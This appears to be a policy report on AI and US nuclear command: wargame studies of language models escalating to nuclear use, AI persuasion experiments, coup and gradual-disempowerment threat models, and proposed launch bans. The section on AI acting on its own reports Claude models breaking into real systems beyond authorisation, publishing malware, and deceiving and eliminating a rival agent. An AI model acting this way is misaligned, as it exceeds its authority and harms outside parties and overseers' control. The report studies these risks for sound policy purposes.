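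The finding is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. Researchers did not assign people to West Point at random, and the public answered at least two years earlier, when fewer of them would have used AI. Identifying an aircraft in an online survey also involves far less pressure than responding to a missile warning. A president may have much less training than the officers on the call. If the pattern from the nine countries holds for leaders, a president who had used a chatbot enough to feel confident but not enough to learn its faults might be among those most likely to trust it too much.

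Better software may not stop people from relying on it too much. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors from over-reliance when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People could therefore find it hardest to doubt a warning system that had worked perfectly for twenty years.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested the AI advice itself, mostly by placing language models in fictional crises. Rivera and colleagues ran early wargames in 2024 with models that are now obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model in those wargames escalated at first, that peaceful actions were still more common overall, and that most models occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

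In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when losing.

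Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, and a rule simulating accidents raised it to the maximum. The rule could only escalate moves, and it took effect in 86% of the games. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", with fictional states and conditions for victory. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the results cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

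*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the best check on this result, although it did not repeat Payne's games. The researchers gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, collecting 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

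A third test, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), produced the opposite result. Nine models advised a country in a board game where only that country had nuclear weapons, its opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so comparing its results shows how much the set-up matters.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
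|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a state through a long contest with a winner | Tactical use in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on the final move of a game against a defenceless opponent | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

The percentages measure different things, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one in a single question. Even so, they show that GPT-5.2 can't be described simply as cautious or aggressive. Small changes within a study also affected the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning in Touchent's game, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and that for 24% of the questions a model gave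 both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

This inconsistency is probably more worrying than any single rate of nuclear use for someone who wants to use a model as an adviser. An official who asks once gets one confident answer and cannot see that the next four might differ. A supplier could also change a model's advice by changing its instructions or the language it reasons in, without anyone in the government deciding on a new policy.

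Simulations like these can expose such weaknesses before anyone relies on a model, but they cannot show what a president would do with the advice. Payne's models commanded states rather than advising people. Neither his study nor the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues tested human experts in the same situations, so it is unclear whether people would have been more restrained. A real AI adviser would also have its own instructions, documents and tools. Better evidence would come from exercises in which experienced officials make the decisions, some with the software and some without it.

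### Could AI give a president more time?

AI could also prevent some false alarms. Agahi suggests it could recognise readings from a faulty sensor, compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and rule out objects whose speed or altitude does not fit a missile. A program that recognised a failing chip might have prevented the 1980 alarms. The 1979 test data would have been harder to catch because they imitated an attack. Software that saw only those data might have given them a high rating.

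Faster analysis could give the president more time, but it would help with consulting advisers more than with finding out whether an attack was real. If AI finished the warning steps by minute four instead of minute nine, the president would gain five minutes, enough to bring more advisers into the call. Radar, the second source of warning, would still detect the missiles only between minutes ten and fifteen, so all of the extra time would come before it reported.

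These gains also depend on the rest of the system. The sensors have to remain independent, and officers need to see when the sensors disagree. Tests have to include broken equipment and deliberate deception. Commanders would have to give the president the minutes saved instead of planning for a faster launch.

People also have to keep checking the system's alarms. In the earlier example, the original system produces 100 false alarms every 1,000 years. If officers wrongly accept one in 1,000 of them, they accept an average of 0.1 false alarms over that period. If AI cuts the number of false alarms to ten, but officers come to trust the system and accept one in 50, the average doubles to 0.2. Cutting false alarms tenfold makes a mistaken launch less likely only if officers become less than ten times as likely to accept each one.

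## Could AI systems get the rules themselves changed?

Rules on nuclear launch change when a president signs a directive, legislators vote, or officers follow a new procedure. AI could affect these acts by drafting the text, persuading the people who decide, replacing officials whose cooperation a leader would otherwise need, or gaining influence that nobody meant to give it. There is good evidence that AI can write a law that passes and can change the views of ordinary voters. The claims that a small group could use AI to seize power, or that people could gradually lose control of their governments, rest mostly on argument. AI models have exceeded their authority in tests, but none is publicly known to have changed a nuclear control.

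| Route | What people would still have to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts the rule | Sign it or vote for it | At least one city has passed a law that AI wrote |
| AI persuades voters or officials | Sign or vote, after changing their minds | Large experiments on the public, none of them on officials |
| A small group uses AI to take power | Run the weapons and accept the group's orders | Argument about future systems |
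| People gradually lose influence over the state | Keep signing and voting, with less understanding of what they approve | Argument, with some historical parallels |
| An AI system acts against human wishes | Give it access and fail to stop it | Models have entered real systems without permission, but not to change a rule |

### Writing the rules

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it did not reveal ChatGPT's role until after it took effect, according to the Associated Press. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to help write new laws and amend old ones. Neither example is specifically about nuclear rules, and no government is publicly known to have used AI to write one.

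The councillors in Porto Alegre still had to vote on the ordinance, but their vote was a weaker check than it appeared because they did not know who or what had written it. A classified nuclear directive would have far fewer readers than a city ordinance, and a president can sign such a directive in a day.

Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In 2026, the American promise to keep a human in the loop lost the phrase "all actions". Nothing suggests that AI had a part in this, but if a model had drafted the new version, a busy official might easily have missed the difference.

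AI could also help officials research a rule and predict whether it would pass. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which compares language models' reasoning with the official reasons for Romanian bills, cites several such experiments. In one, AI agents carried out labour-intensive legislative research. In another, Kreutner and colleagues used a model to simulate votes in the European Parliament, and it scored 0.793 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. An official could use such a tool to compare several versions of a rule and pick the one most likely to pass.

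The same paper cites a finding by Bandaru and colleagues that several models debating politics drifted towards left-leaning positions, even when the researchers had given them opposing identities. An official who asks one copy of a model to argue for a nuclear rule and another to argue against it may therefore get less disagreement than they expect.

Still, drafting is mostly a way of carrying out a decision somebody has already made. To show that AI had helped cause a change, a historian would need records of what officials wanted before and after they consulted the model. Governments rarely publish such records for nuclear policy.

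### Persuading voters

Four unusually large studies have measured AI persuasion by having people talk for a few minutes with a language model instructed to change their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was the largest, with 19 models and 707 political issues. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people did afterwards. A *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, summarised by the Washington think tank AEI, tested chatbots that argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections.

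| Experiments | Participants | Effect of talking to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | Agreement with a political statement moved 9.4 points out of 100 on average |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 19,145 | Support for an immigration policy rose by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14,779 | The share signing a real petition rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another |
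| Lin and colleagues, as reported by AEI | More than 2,000 in the American experiment | Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and the shifts in Canada and Poland were about 10 points |

A month after people talked to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the change in their views remained, so an initial shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four.

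The models were most persuasive when they made a large number of factual claims, many of which were wrong. The 2025 study estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Under those conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation. The inaccuracy does not seem to explain the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

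This kind of persuasion also takes few resources. With extra training, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Tailoring the argument to the individual made it less than a point more persuasive. The models in Chen and colleagues' first experiment never refused to persuade someone.

However, voters have little direct say over nuclear launch, since most of the American rules can change without a vote in Congress. A campaign to loosen them would have to help elect a sympathetic president or Congress, who might still not act. It would also have to get voters' attention, and few would choose to spend nine minutes discussing nuclear command and control with a chatbot, as the experimenters paid their participants to do.

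People who want stricter rules can use the same tools. One of the petitions in the 2026 experiments, "Stop the risk of nuclear war", came from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a British pressure group. The effects on signing were fairly consistent across petitions and came mostly from people who already supported the cause. That pattern probably favours disarmament campaigners, since no large group of voters seems to want an automated launch system already.

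### Persuading the people who decide

A campaign aimed at officials would need to reach far fewer people than one aimed at the public. One president can drop the human-in-the-loop promise, and one defence secretary can amend the surety directive. But the large experiments all tested members of the public, so it is a guess how far their results apply to a president or a general.

Officials might be harder to persuade because they know the subject, have staff who will argue back, and may distrust the source. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an American experiment in which a warning about political bias cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, leaving most of it in place.

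There are also reasons to think that officials might be easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues see people's unwillingness to sit through long, fact-filled conversations as perhaps the main obstacle to AI persuasion outside the laboratory. That obstacle doesn't apply to an official who already uses an AI assistant all day. Fewer people can also check the claims in a classified paper. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which Nature Asia (2025) gives as a reason to doubt that the study's effects would appear in real politics. In the 2026 experiments, by contrast, the models had instructions to hide their aim.

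Schwartz and Horowitz's survey of British MPs found that legislators respond to what they read about nuclear weapons. This is only weak evidence that AI systems could get the rules changed, because people wrote the text and the MPs were answering a questionnaire.

An average shift is also a poor predictor of whether a particular person will sign. Suppose a defence secretary's support for automating part of the launch process is 30 out of 100. A ten-point shift raises it to 40, and the secretary still refuses. If support starts at 45, the same shift could persuade the secretary to sign. AI persuasion therefore seems most dangerous where officials are already close to changing a rule, for example because they believe a rival has automated first.

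If persuasion worked, none of the legal checks would catch it, because the official would sign willingly and with full authority. But in all of these experiments, people had told the model what to argue for. The experiments are evidence that someone could use AI to change a rule, but not that a model would push for a change nobody had asked for.

### Taking power without officials' cooperation

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to administer, and a government can fall if enough of them refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove much of this dependence on other people. It focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. If AI can do that work, whoever controls the AI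 needs fewer people to cooperate.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make a coup more likely. Leaders could replace a human workforce, whose loyalties would be divided, with an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could give an AI system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. And a few people could have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. Davidson and his colleagues expect heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies to be the most likely to attempt a coup, and they think one could happen in an established democracy.

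An American president who wanted software to send a launch order would need many people's help, and this would restrain them more than the law would. A loyal AI workforce would greatly weaken that restraint, because fewer people could object if AI wrote the legal opinion and built the software. The missile crews would be a weak last check, since they act on any message with matching codes.

A group outside the chain of command would have a much harder time. However good its AI was at planning, the group would still need officers to hand over the codes or accept it as the lawful authority. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum makes things a little harder for the leaders of an AI company, because it aims to stop companies from changing the government's AI systems without permission. The memorandum also removes one way a company could refuse a president.

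It is less clear whether people who seized power with AI would automate nuclear launch. They might want to, since an officer who can refuse an order is a danger to a leader with few loyal supporters. But such leaders also like to keep decisions for themselves, so they seem more likely to remove other people's ability to refuse than to give up the launch decision. The result could be a system with one human in the loop whom nobody can restrain, which is already close to the American arrangement of sole authority.

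The Forethought argument is coherent, but it depends on how much expert work AI can do and on who has access to it. AI doing enough of that work looks less remote than it did in 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a figure that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, though leading software research inside a company is still far from replacing an army. The question of access is harder to judge, because a plotter's advantage would shrink if courts, legislators and rival agencies had equally good systems.

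### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control of a government without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that elections are only part of the reason states serve their citizens. States also need citizens to pay taxes, staff the army and police, and run the legal system. If AI replaces citizens in most of these roles, governments have less reason to care what citizens want. The paper compares this with states that live off oil revenue, which can be less responsive because they need little tax from their people.

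Each step towards this outcome could look sensible at the time. A government might adopt AI because its rivals have, because it is cheaper than a civil servant, or because software does not take bribes or build its own power base. Politicians might then ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Elections would continue, but the winners would understand less and less of what they were approving.

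The economic part of this argument applies poorly to nuclear weapons. The United States has 450 launch facilities and, at ten officers for every fifty missiles, needs only about 90 officers on duty at a time to staff them. Replacing those officers would save almost nothing compared with the cost of the command system. The part about competition between states applies much better, since Lowther and McGiffin already cite shrinking decision time as a reason for an American dead hand.

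Gradual replacement is more likely higher up the chain, in warning, planning and legal advice, and it could later lead to changes in the rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and organisations to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over. If the armed forces stopped training officers to interpret raw sensor data because software did it better, a rule that an officer must confirm each warning would add delay without adding judgment. Officials could then repeal the rule in good faith as a routine simplification, without anyone having to persuade or deceive them.

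*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people steadily lose influence. This is a weakness, because people who were losing their jobs and their say in government would have good reason to vote for limits while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that the losses would reinforce one another. For example, companies that profited from AI could use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and AI could make it harder for citizens to organise.

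Neither side can cite a country where this has happened. The comparison with oil states makes the mechanism plausible, but those states still need human soldiers and officials, and oil, unlike AI, cannot draft laws. The argument is more useful as a description of what could go wrong than as a forecast, and it includes no date by which anyone could check it.

### Could an AI system act on its own?

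The most demanding possibility is that an AI system deliberately gains control over nuclear weapons or the rules that govern them. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examines an extreme version, in which AI wipes out humanity through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or malicious geoengineering. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND concluded that AI is currently unlikely to do this on its own. It could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

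RAND's researchers also thought nuclear war was unlikely to cause human extinction, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. But a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without wiping out humanity, so the risk of catastrophe could be much higher than the risk of extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist calls nuclear war a more tangible concern than AI doom.

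The study's conditions are more useful here than its verdict. At present, people decide whether an AI system has access to launch equipment and whether it has any decision-making power. Changing a rule would not be enough to give it either. Even if a forged or manipulated directive allowed software to order a launch, someone would still have to connect the software to the transmitters and give it the codes. A system that already had this access would be more troubling, because it would not need a rule allowing it to order a launch.

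Recent models have gained access that nobody meant to give them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database.

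Anthropic first thought that the models had believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, but other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them the same evidence without the rest of the task. When the researchers re-ran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

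Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake that bears more directly on authority. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. It went ahead much less often when given added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An AI system that maintained missile-warning software might likewise assume that it was allowed to change an alert threshold because it was able to. No such case is known, but one could occur without the model wanting power.

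The incidents do not show a model seeking political influence. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, down from 80% but still a high rate. These findings are Anthropic's account of its own products, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

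Other evidence is more worrying. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions in that test. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Mythos 5 shut down a rival in a controlled experiment where several agents competed for resources. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

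METR reviewed that rating in October 2026, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

If a government connected an AI system to its nuclear command today because of a low risk rating, it would be relying on a judgment about models it would probably replace within a year or two. The rating also covers catastrophic risk in general rather than influence over nuclear policy.

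For now, AI is most likely to help change a nuclear rule by assisting an official who already wants it loosened, which is also the route that requires the least from the AI. The official could ask a model to draft the new rule and argue for it, then sign the result. The evidence on drafting and persuasion makes this plausible, although a willing lawyer could do the same work given a few more weeks.

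## What would a binding national ban need to contain?

No American law forbids software from ordering a nuclear launch. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban as part of its draft of the yearly defence act, but as of 5 December negotiators had not published the final text, so it was unclear whether the ban had survived. The ban would cover only the final decision. Software could still assess warnings of an attack and rank the options, and a president could try to get around the ban by signing a conditional order in advance.

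### Where the 2027 defence bill stands

The committee finished its draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. Liang reports that it would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban comes largely from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted that bill into the base text, which suggests the ban itself was not very controversial on the committee.

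The full Senate has moved more slowly. On 14 July a motion to take up the bill got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's next update. By early December the act was in the final stages of negotiation (Jewish Insider, *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding*, 2026). On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, began the procedure for a package that could combine the act with government funding, which runs out on 11 December. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reports that Thune expected the text might come out that weekend.

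Provisions from a committee draft can disappear at this stage. A year earlier, the Senate's draft required the first Sentinel missiles, which will replace today's land-based force, to be ready for use by 30 September 2033. The final act left out that deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The launch ban has a fair chance of passing, since the administration renewed its own promise of human control in May. But in the Coons-Reed bill, the ban is one line in a long section that also sets review procedures for autonomous weapons and limits domestic surveillance. It would be safer for the committee to put the ban in a separate section, because negotiators could drop the current one over surveillance and lose the ban too.

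### What the bills would forbid

Members of Congress have proposed several wordings for a ban. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced a bill to bar federal spending on using an autonomous weapon system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or select targets for one. They defined this as human control over the targets and the time, place and manner of use. The bill never became law.

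Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* uses a direct prohibition instead of a funding ban. Under the bill, the defence secretary "may not use autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for the decision to initiate a nuclear launch. The word "autonomy" is an improvement on Section 1638, which mentions only AI and might not cover a simple automatic trigger. The bill exempts some systems, including certain defensive weapons, from its review procedures, but not from the launch ban.

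However, the Coons-Reed ban applies to the defence secretary and does not mention the president. It would cover the armed forces, but probably not a White House adviser who asked a language model whether to launch. It also applies "except as may be provided in another statute". This phrase may be harmless, since Congress can always override an old law with a new one, but it gives government lawyers a reason to search other defence laws for something that looks like permission.

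The committee added "detonation", which would cover a device like the one Lowther and McGiffin describe on early B-52s. That device was meant to set off the bombs if the crew was incapacitated, and a ban on launch decisions alone might not cover it.

Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, introduced a broader bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. Liang reports that it would ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting, which the committee left out of its draft. The bill would also set up an approval procedure for "high-consequence" AI, including any AI that selects targets for, launches or detonates a nuclear weapon. Before the department used such a system in operations, an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm in writing that the system had met the bill's requirements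 for testing, legal review and training. The department would have to name an accountable person with the "practical ability" to override or shut down the system. The armed services committees would receive 15 days' notice or, in extraordinary circumstances, notice within 48 hours afterwards.

Gillibrand's definition of high-consequence AI mentions any use relating to NC3, so the defence secretary could apply the approval procedure to warning and advice software. The procedure suits such software better than a ban, because some of it could make false alarms less likely. But the procedure is a poor safeguard for the launch decision itself, because an official could approve a use of AI that a ban would forbid.

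Other Democrats proposed limits on military AI in 2026. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would also keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. The committee took substantial parts of its text from a bill by Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam.

### What the bans would miss

The table applies the four main texts to six cases. The Gillibrand column covers only the approval procedure.

| Case | Markey-Lieu | Coons-Reed | Senate committee | Gillibrand |
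|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software orders a launch because of its own reading of the sensors | Banned | Banned | Banned | Needs approval |
| A device on a bomber detonates its bombs when the crew is incapacitated | Probably banned | Unclear | Banned | Needs approval if it uses AI |
| Software ranks the targets and the president accepts the top option | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably needs approval |
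| Software declares an attack confirmed and the president responds | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Needs approval if the secretary designates it |
| Software transmits an order the president has just given | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably needs approval |
| Software launches under conditions the president set months earlier | Probably banned | Disputable | Disputable | Needs approval |

The committee's ban does not apply to software that ranks targets, because the president still makes the decision. The Markey-Lieu bill mentions selecting targets, but planning software probably doesn't count as a weapon system under the bill.

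An alert that wrongly confirms an attack is more dangerous. Suppose software combines a satellite fault with an ambiguous radar reading and reports high confidence in an attack, and the president orders retaliation at minute sixteen. A human made the decision, as all of these bans require, but a software error led to it.

Using software to send an order that a president has already given looks much less worrying, and it could make the system more reliable by routing the message around damaged equipment. The risk is that the software sends an order nobody has given, which the crews would obey. Congress could address this by requiring a person in the war room to confirm the president's decision before each message goes out.

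The conditional order is the hardest case for a drafter. Suppose a president signs one in January, to take effect if sensors confirm a large attack and nobody can reach the president or a successor. In June, the software finds that both conditions are met. The better reading of "decision to initiate" seems to be that the software made the decision in June, because it alone determined that there was an attack, which nobody could have known in January. But an administration could argue that the president made the decision in January and the software only carried it out.

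Congress could settle it in advance with wording like this:

> No federal money may be used to design, build, connect or operate a system that can start a nuclear launch order unless a person with lawful authority has decided on that launch. A decision does not count if it takes effect only when a machine judges that a condition has been met.

The second sentence would rule out the January directive, as well as Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. It would still allow a president to authorise officers in advance, because an officer would decide whether to launch. Even a system like the Soviet Perimeter might be legal, if the official in the bunker was free to refuse.

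Supporters of a dead hand would object that this wording removes the guarantee of retaliation after an attack has killed everyone with the authority to order it. That is a real drawback, but surviving submarines and launch authority delegated to people in advance can reduce much of the same risk.

The wording still wouldn't cover an AI system that gives a false warning or ranks options badly. AI used for warning or for ranking options needs rules on testing and disclosure rather than a ban.

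### Can Congress bind the commander in chief?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, fund the armed forces and make rules to govern them. The Supreme Court enforced a limit set by Congress in *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorised the navy to seize certain ships sailing to French ports, but the president's orders also covered ships sailing from them. The Court held a captain liable for following the orders. In the steel seizure case of 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress.

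Defenders of presidential power reply that an army needs one commander. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in a separate opinion that Congress cannot interfere with the command of the forces or the conduct of campaigns. The framers also meant the president to be able to repel sudden attacks without waiting for Congress, and retaliating against a nuclear strike is close to that.

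The dispute depends on whether a ban regulates the armed forces' equipment and procedures or takes a military choice away from the president. A ban on machine launches looks much more like regulation, because the president could still order any strike at any time and would lose only the ability to have a machine decide whether one was needed. A president might answer that the ban prevents the armed forces from carrying out a valid order after the leadership is dead. Congress's case would then be strongest if it had never paid for the system, because a president has no constitutional right to equipment that Congress has not funded.

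Congress has set minimum numbers of land-based missiles and launch facilities by law. This is a precedent for regulating the nuclear force, but a weaker one for limiting how a president orders its use.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), issued on 21 July, sets out the Trump administration's objections to the House defence bill. One section of the bill would require the defence department to send Congress plans and analysis 60 days before changing a geographic military command. The administration said this raised "significant constitutional questions" because it infringed on the president's role as commander in chief. An existing law imposes a similar 60-day wait before a president implements a new nuclear employment strategy, and the administration might well doubt that law's constitutionality too.

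Its list did not mention a ban on AI launch decisions. This is only weak evidence that the administration would accept one, because the statement was about the House bill and the committee's ban is in the Senate bill. The administration has also welcomed laws that match its own policies. The White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) on signing the previous defence act praised the act for codifying parts of more than a dozen executive orders. Writing the May promise on human control into law might therefore meet less resistance than a new rule would, although Congress would have to decide whether one person somewhere in the process is enough.

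### Would an administration obey?

A funding ban gives individual officials a reason to comply. Under the Antideficiency Act, someone who knowingly and wilfully spends money that Congress has not made available can face up to two years in prison, although prosecutions are practically unknown. The ban has to cover design and construction, because the government pays for a launch system before anyone uses it.

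The dispute over the Iran war shows how an administration can get around such a ban. Senator Tammy Duckworth and other Democrats want to cut off money for offensive operations against Iran while allowing self-defence. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, calls that limit "a fiction" because the administration has classified all its operations as defensive, according to Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems* (2026). Kennedy was willing to accept it, but he called a ban on spending for the blockade of Iranian ports a "nonstarter". He evidently expected a ban on a named activity to have more effect than a ban on a category the administration could define for itself.

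A launch ban that requires a "human in the loop" would also be open to interpretation. The department has already used that phrase for commanders who release weapons that then choose their own targets. The ban would leave much less to interpret if it named the forbidden connection, for example between warning software and the equipment that formats launch orders.

A ban also needs a way to detect breaches. Congress could require the defence secretary and the head of Strategic Command to certify every year that no system can start a launch order without a human decision. The officials who already assess the nuclear command system every two years could check this too. Certification gives a named person a reason to check, because an official who signed a false statement could be in serious trouble later. But an honest official could still sign a false certificate if nobody had looked closely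 at the software.

Congress can apply pressure if the certificate does not arrive. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the Senate's draft uses reporting duties and limits on travel money to make the department comply. The table of contents of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists one section that restricts the Air Force secretary's travel money until the Senate gets a briefing on a laboratory project, and another that withholds funds until the department submits a strategy for its ageing land-based missiles. The administration strongly opposed a travel limit in the House bill, which suggests officials dislike these limits enough for them to have some effect.

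Congress could also let its committees block a particular system, but a nuclear ban that depended on a committee's objection could fail in court. The Coons-Reed bill would allow the use of some autonomous weapons that a person does not continuously monitor only if no defence committee objected within 30 days. The Supreme Court rejected a similar arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), holding that Congress must pass a law to overturn an executive action. A ban that applies unless Congress passes an exception would not have this problem.

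### Testing the software that informs the decision

Warning and planning programs need a different kind of rule, such as section 1524 of the House bill, which would require metrics for human involvement and constrain AI decision support. The administration opposed that section. The Office of Management and Budget argued that human involvement is hard to define and measure, and that the section would delay tools that could save American lives. It "opposes" this section but "strongly opposes" several others, so there may be room for a compromise.

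The administration has a point about measurement, since counting the people who approve an alert would show very little about whether they checked it. But Strategic Command could measure checking directly by inserting false alarms into exercises and recording how often officers accept them. If officers wrongly accept one in 50, then 200 trials would produce four mistakes on average. If they accept one in 1,000, the same trials would usually produce none. Officers may be more alert when they know it is an exercise, so the real error rate could be higher, but a bad result would still be a clear warning.

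In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a wider risk assessment for AI in NC3. It wants the Pentagon's nuclear policy offices, Strategic Command and the agency that maintains the warheads, among others, to write a common framework. The framework would cover automation bias, invented output from language models, software vulnerabilities and the danger that AI could help an enemy find forces meant to survive a first strike. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would lead in applying it. The federation also wants the AI office and the Pentagon's advanced research agency to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear programmes, so that its members consider AI risks alongside other modernisation decisions.

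This proposal would cover much of what the launch bans miss. But the organisations assessing the risks would include those that want the software, and a defence secretary could withdraw the framework. Congress could require the assessment by law, have the results sent to its committees and have an outside body repeat some of the tests. It could also require a new assessment after any update that changes an alert threshold or the order in which options appear.

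### Should a second person have to agree?

A ban on machine decisions would leave the president's sole authority in place. Several proposals would change that, mostly for first use, when no nuclear attack is under way.

| Proposal | What it would require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, 2018 | For first use, the defence secretary certifies that the order is genuine and the attorney general that it is legal | The president appoints both and can dismiss them |
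| Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, 2018 | Other officials agree to the order, such as the vice president and the Speaker of the House | The Speaker belongs to the legislature, which may not be allowed to share in military command |
| Markey and Lieu's Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act | Congress declares war and expressly authorises a nuclear first strike | An enemy might doubt an American threat to use nuclear weapons first |

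Critics usually object that requiring a second official's consent would weaken deterrence. An enemy could try to kill or cut off the other official, and allies who rely on American nuclear protection might fear that an argument in Washington would stop the United States from defending them. The objection is strong when enemy missiles are already in flight, since a president may have only six minutes to decide whether to retaliate and might not reach a second person.

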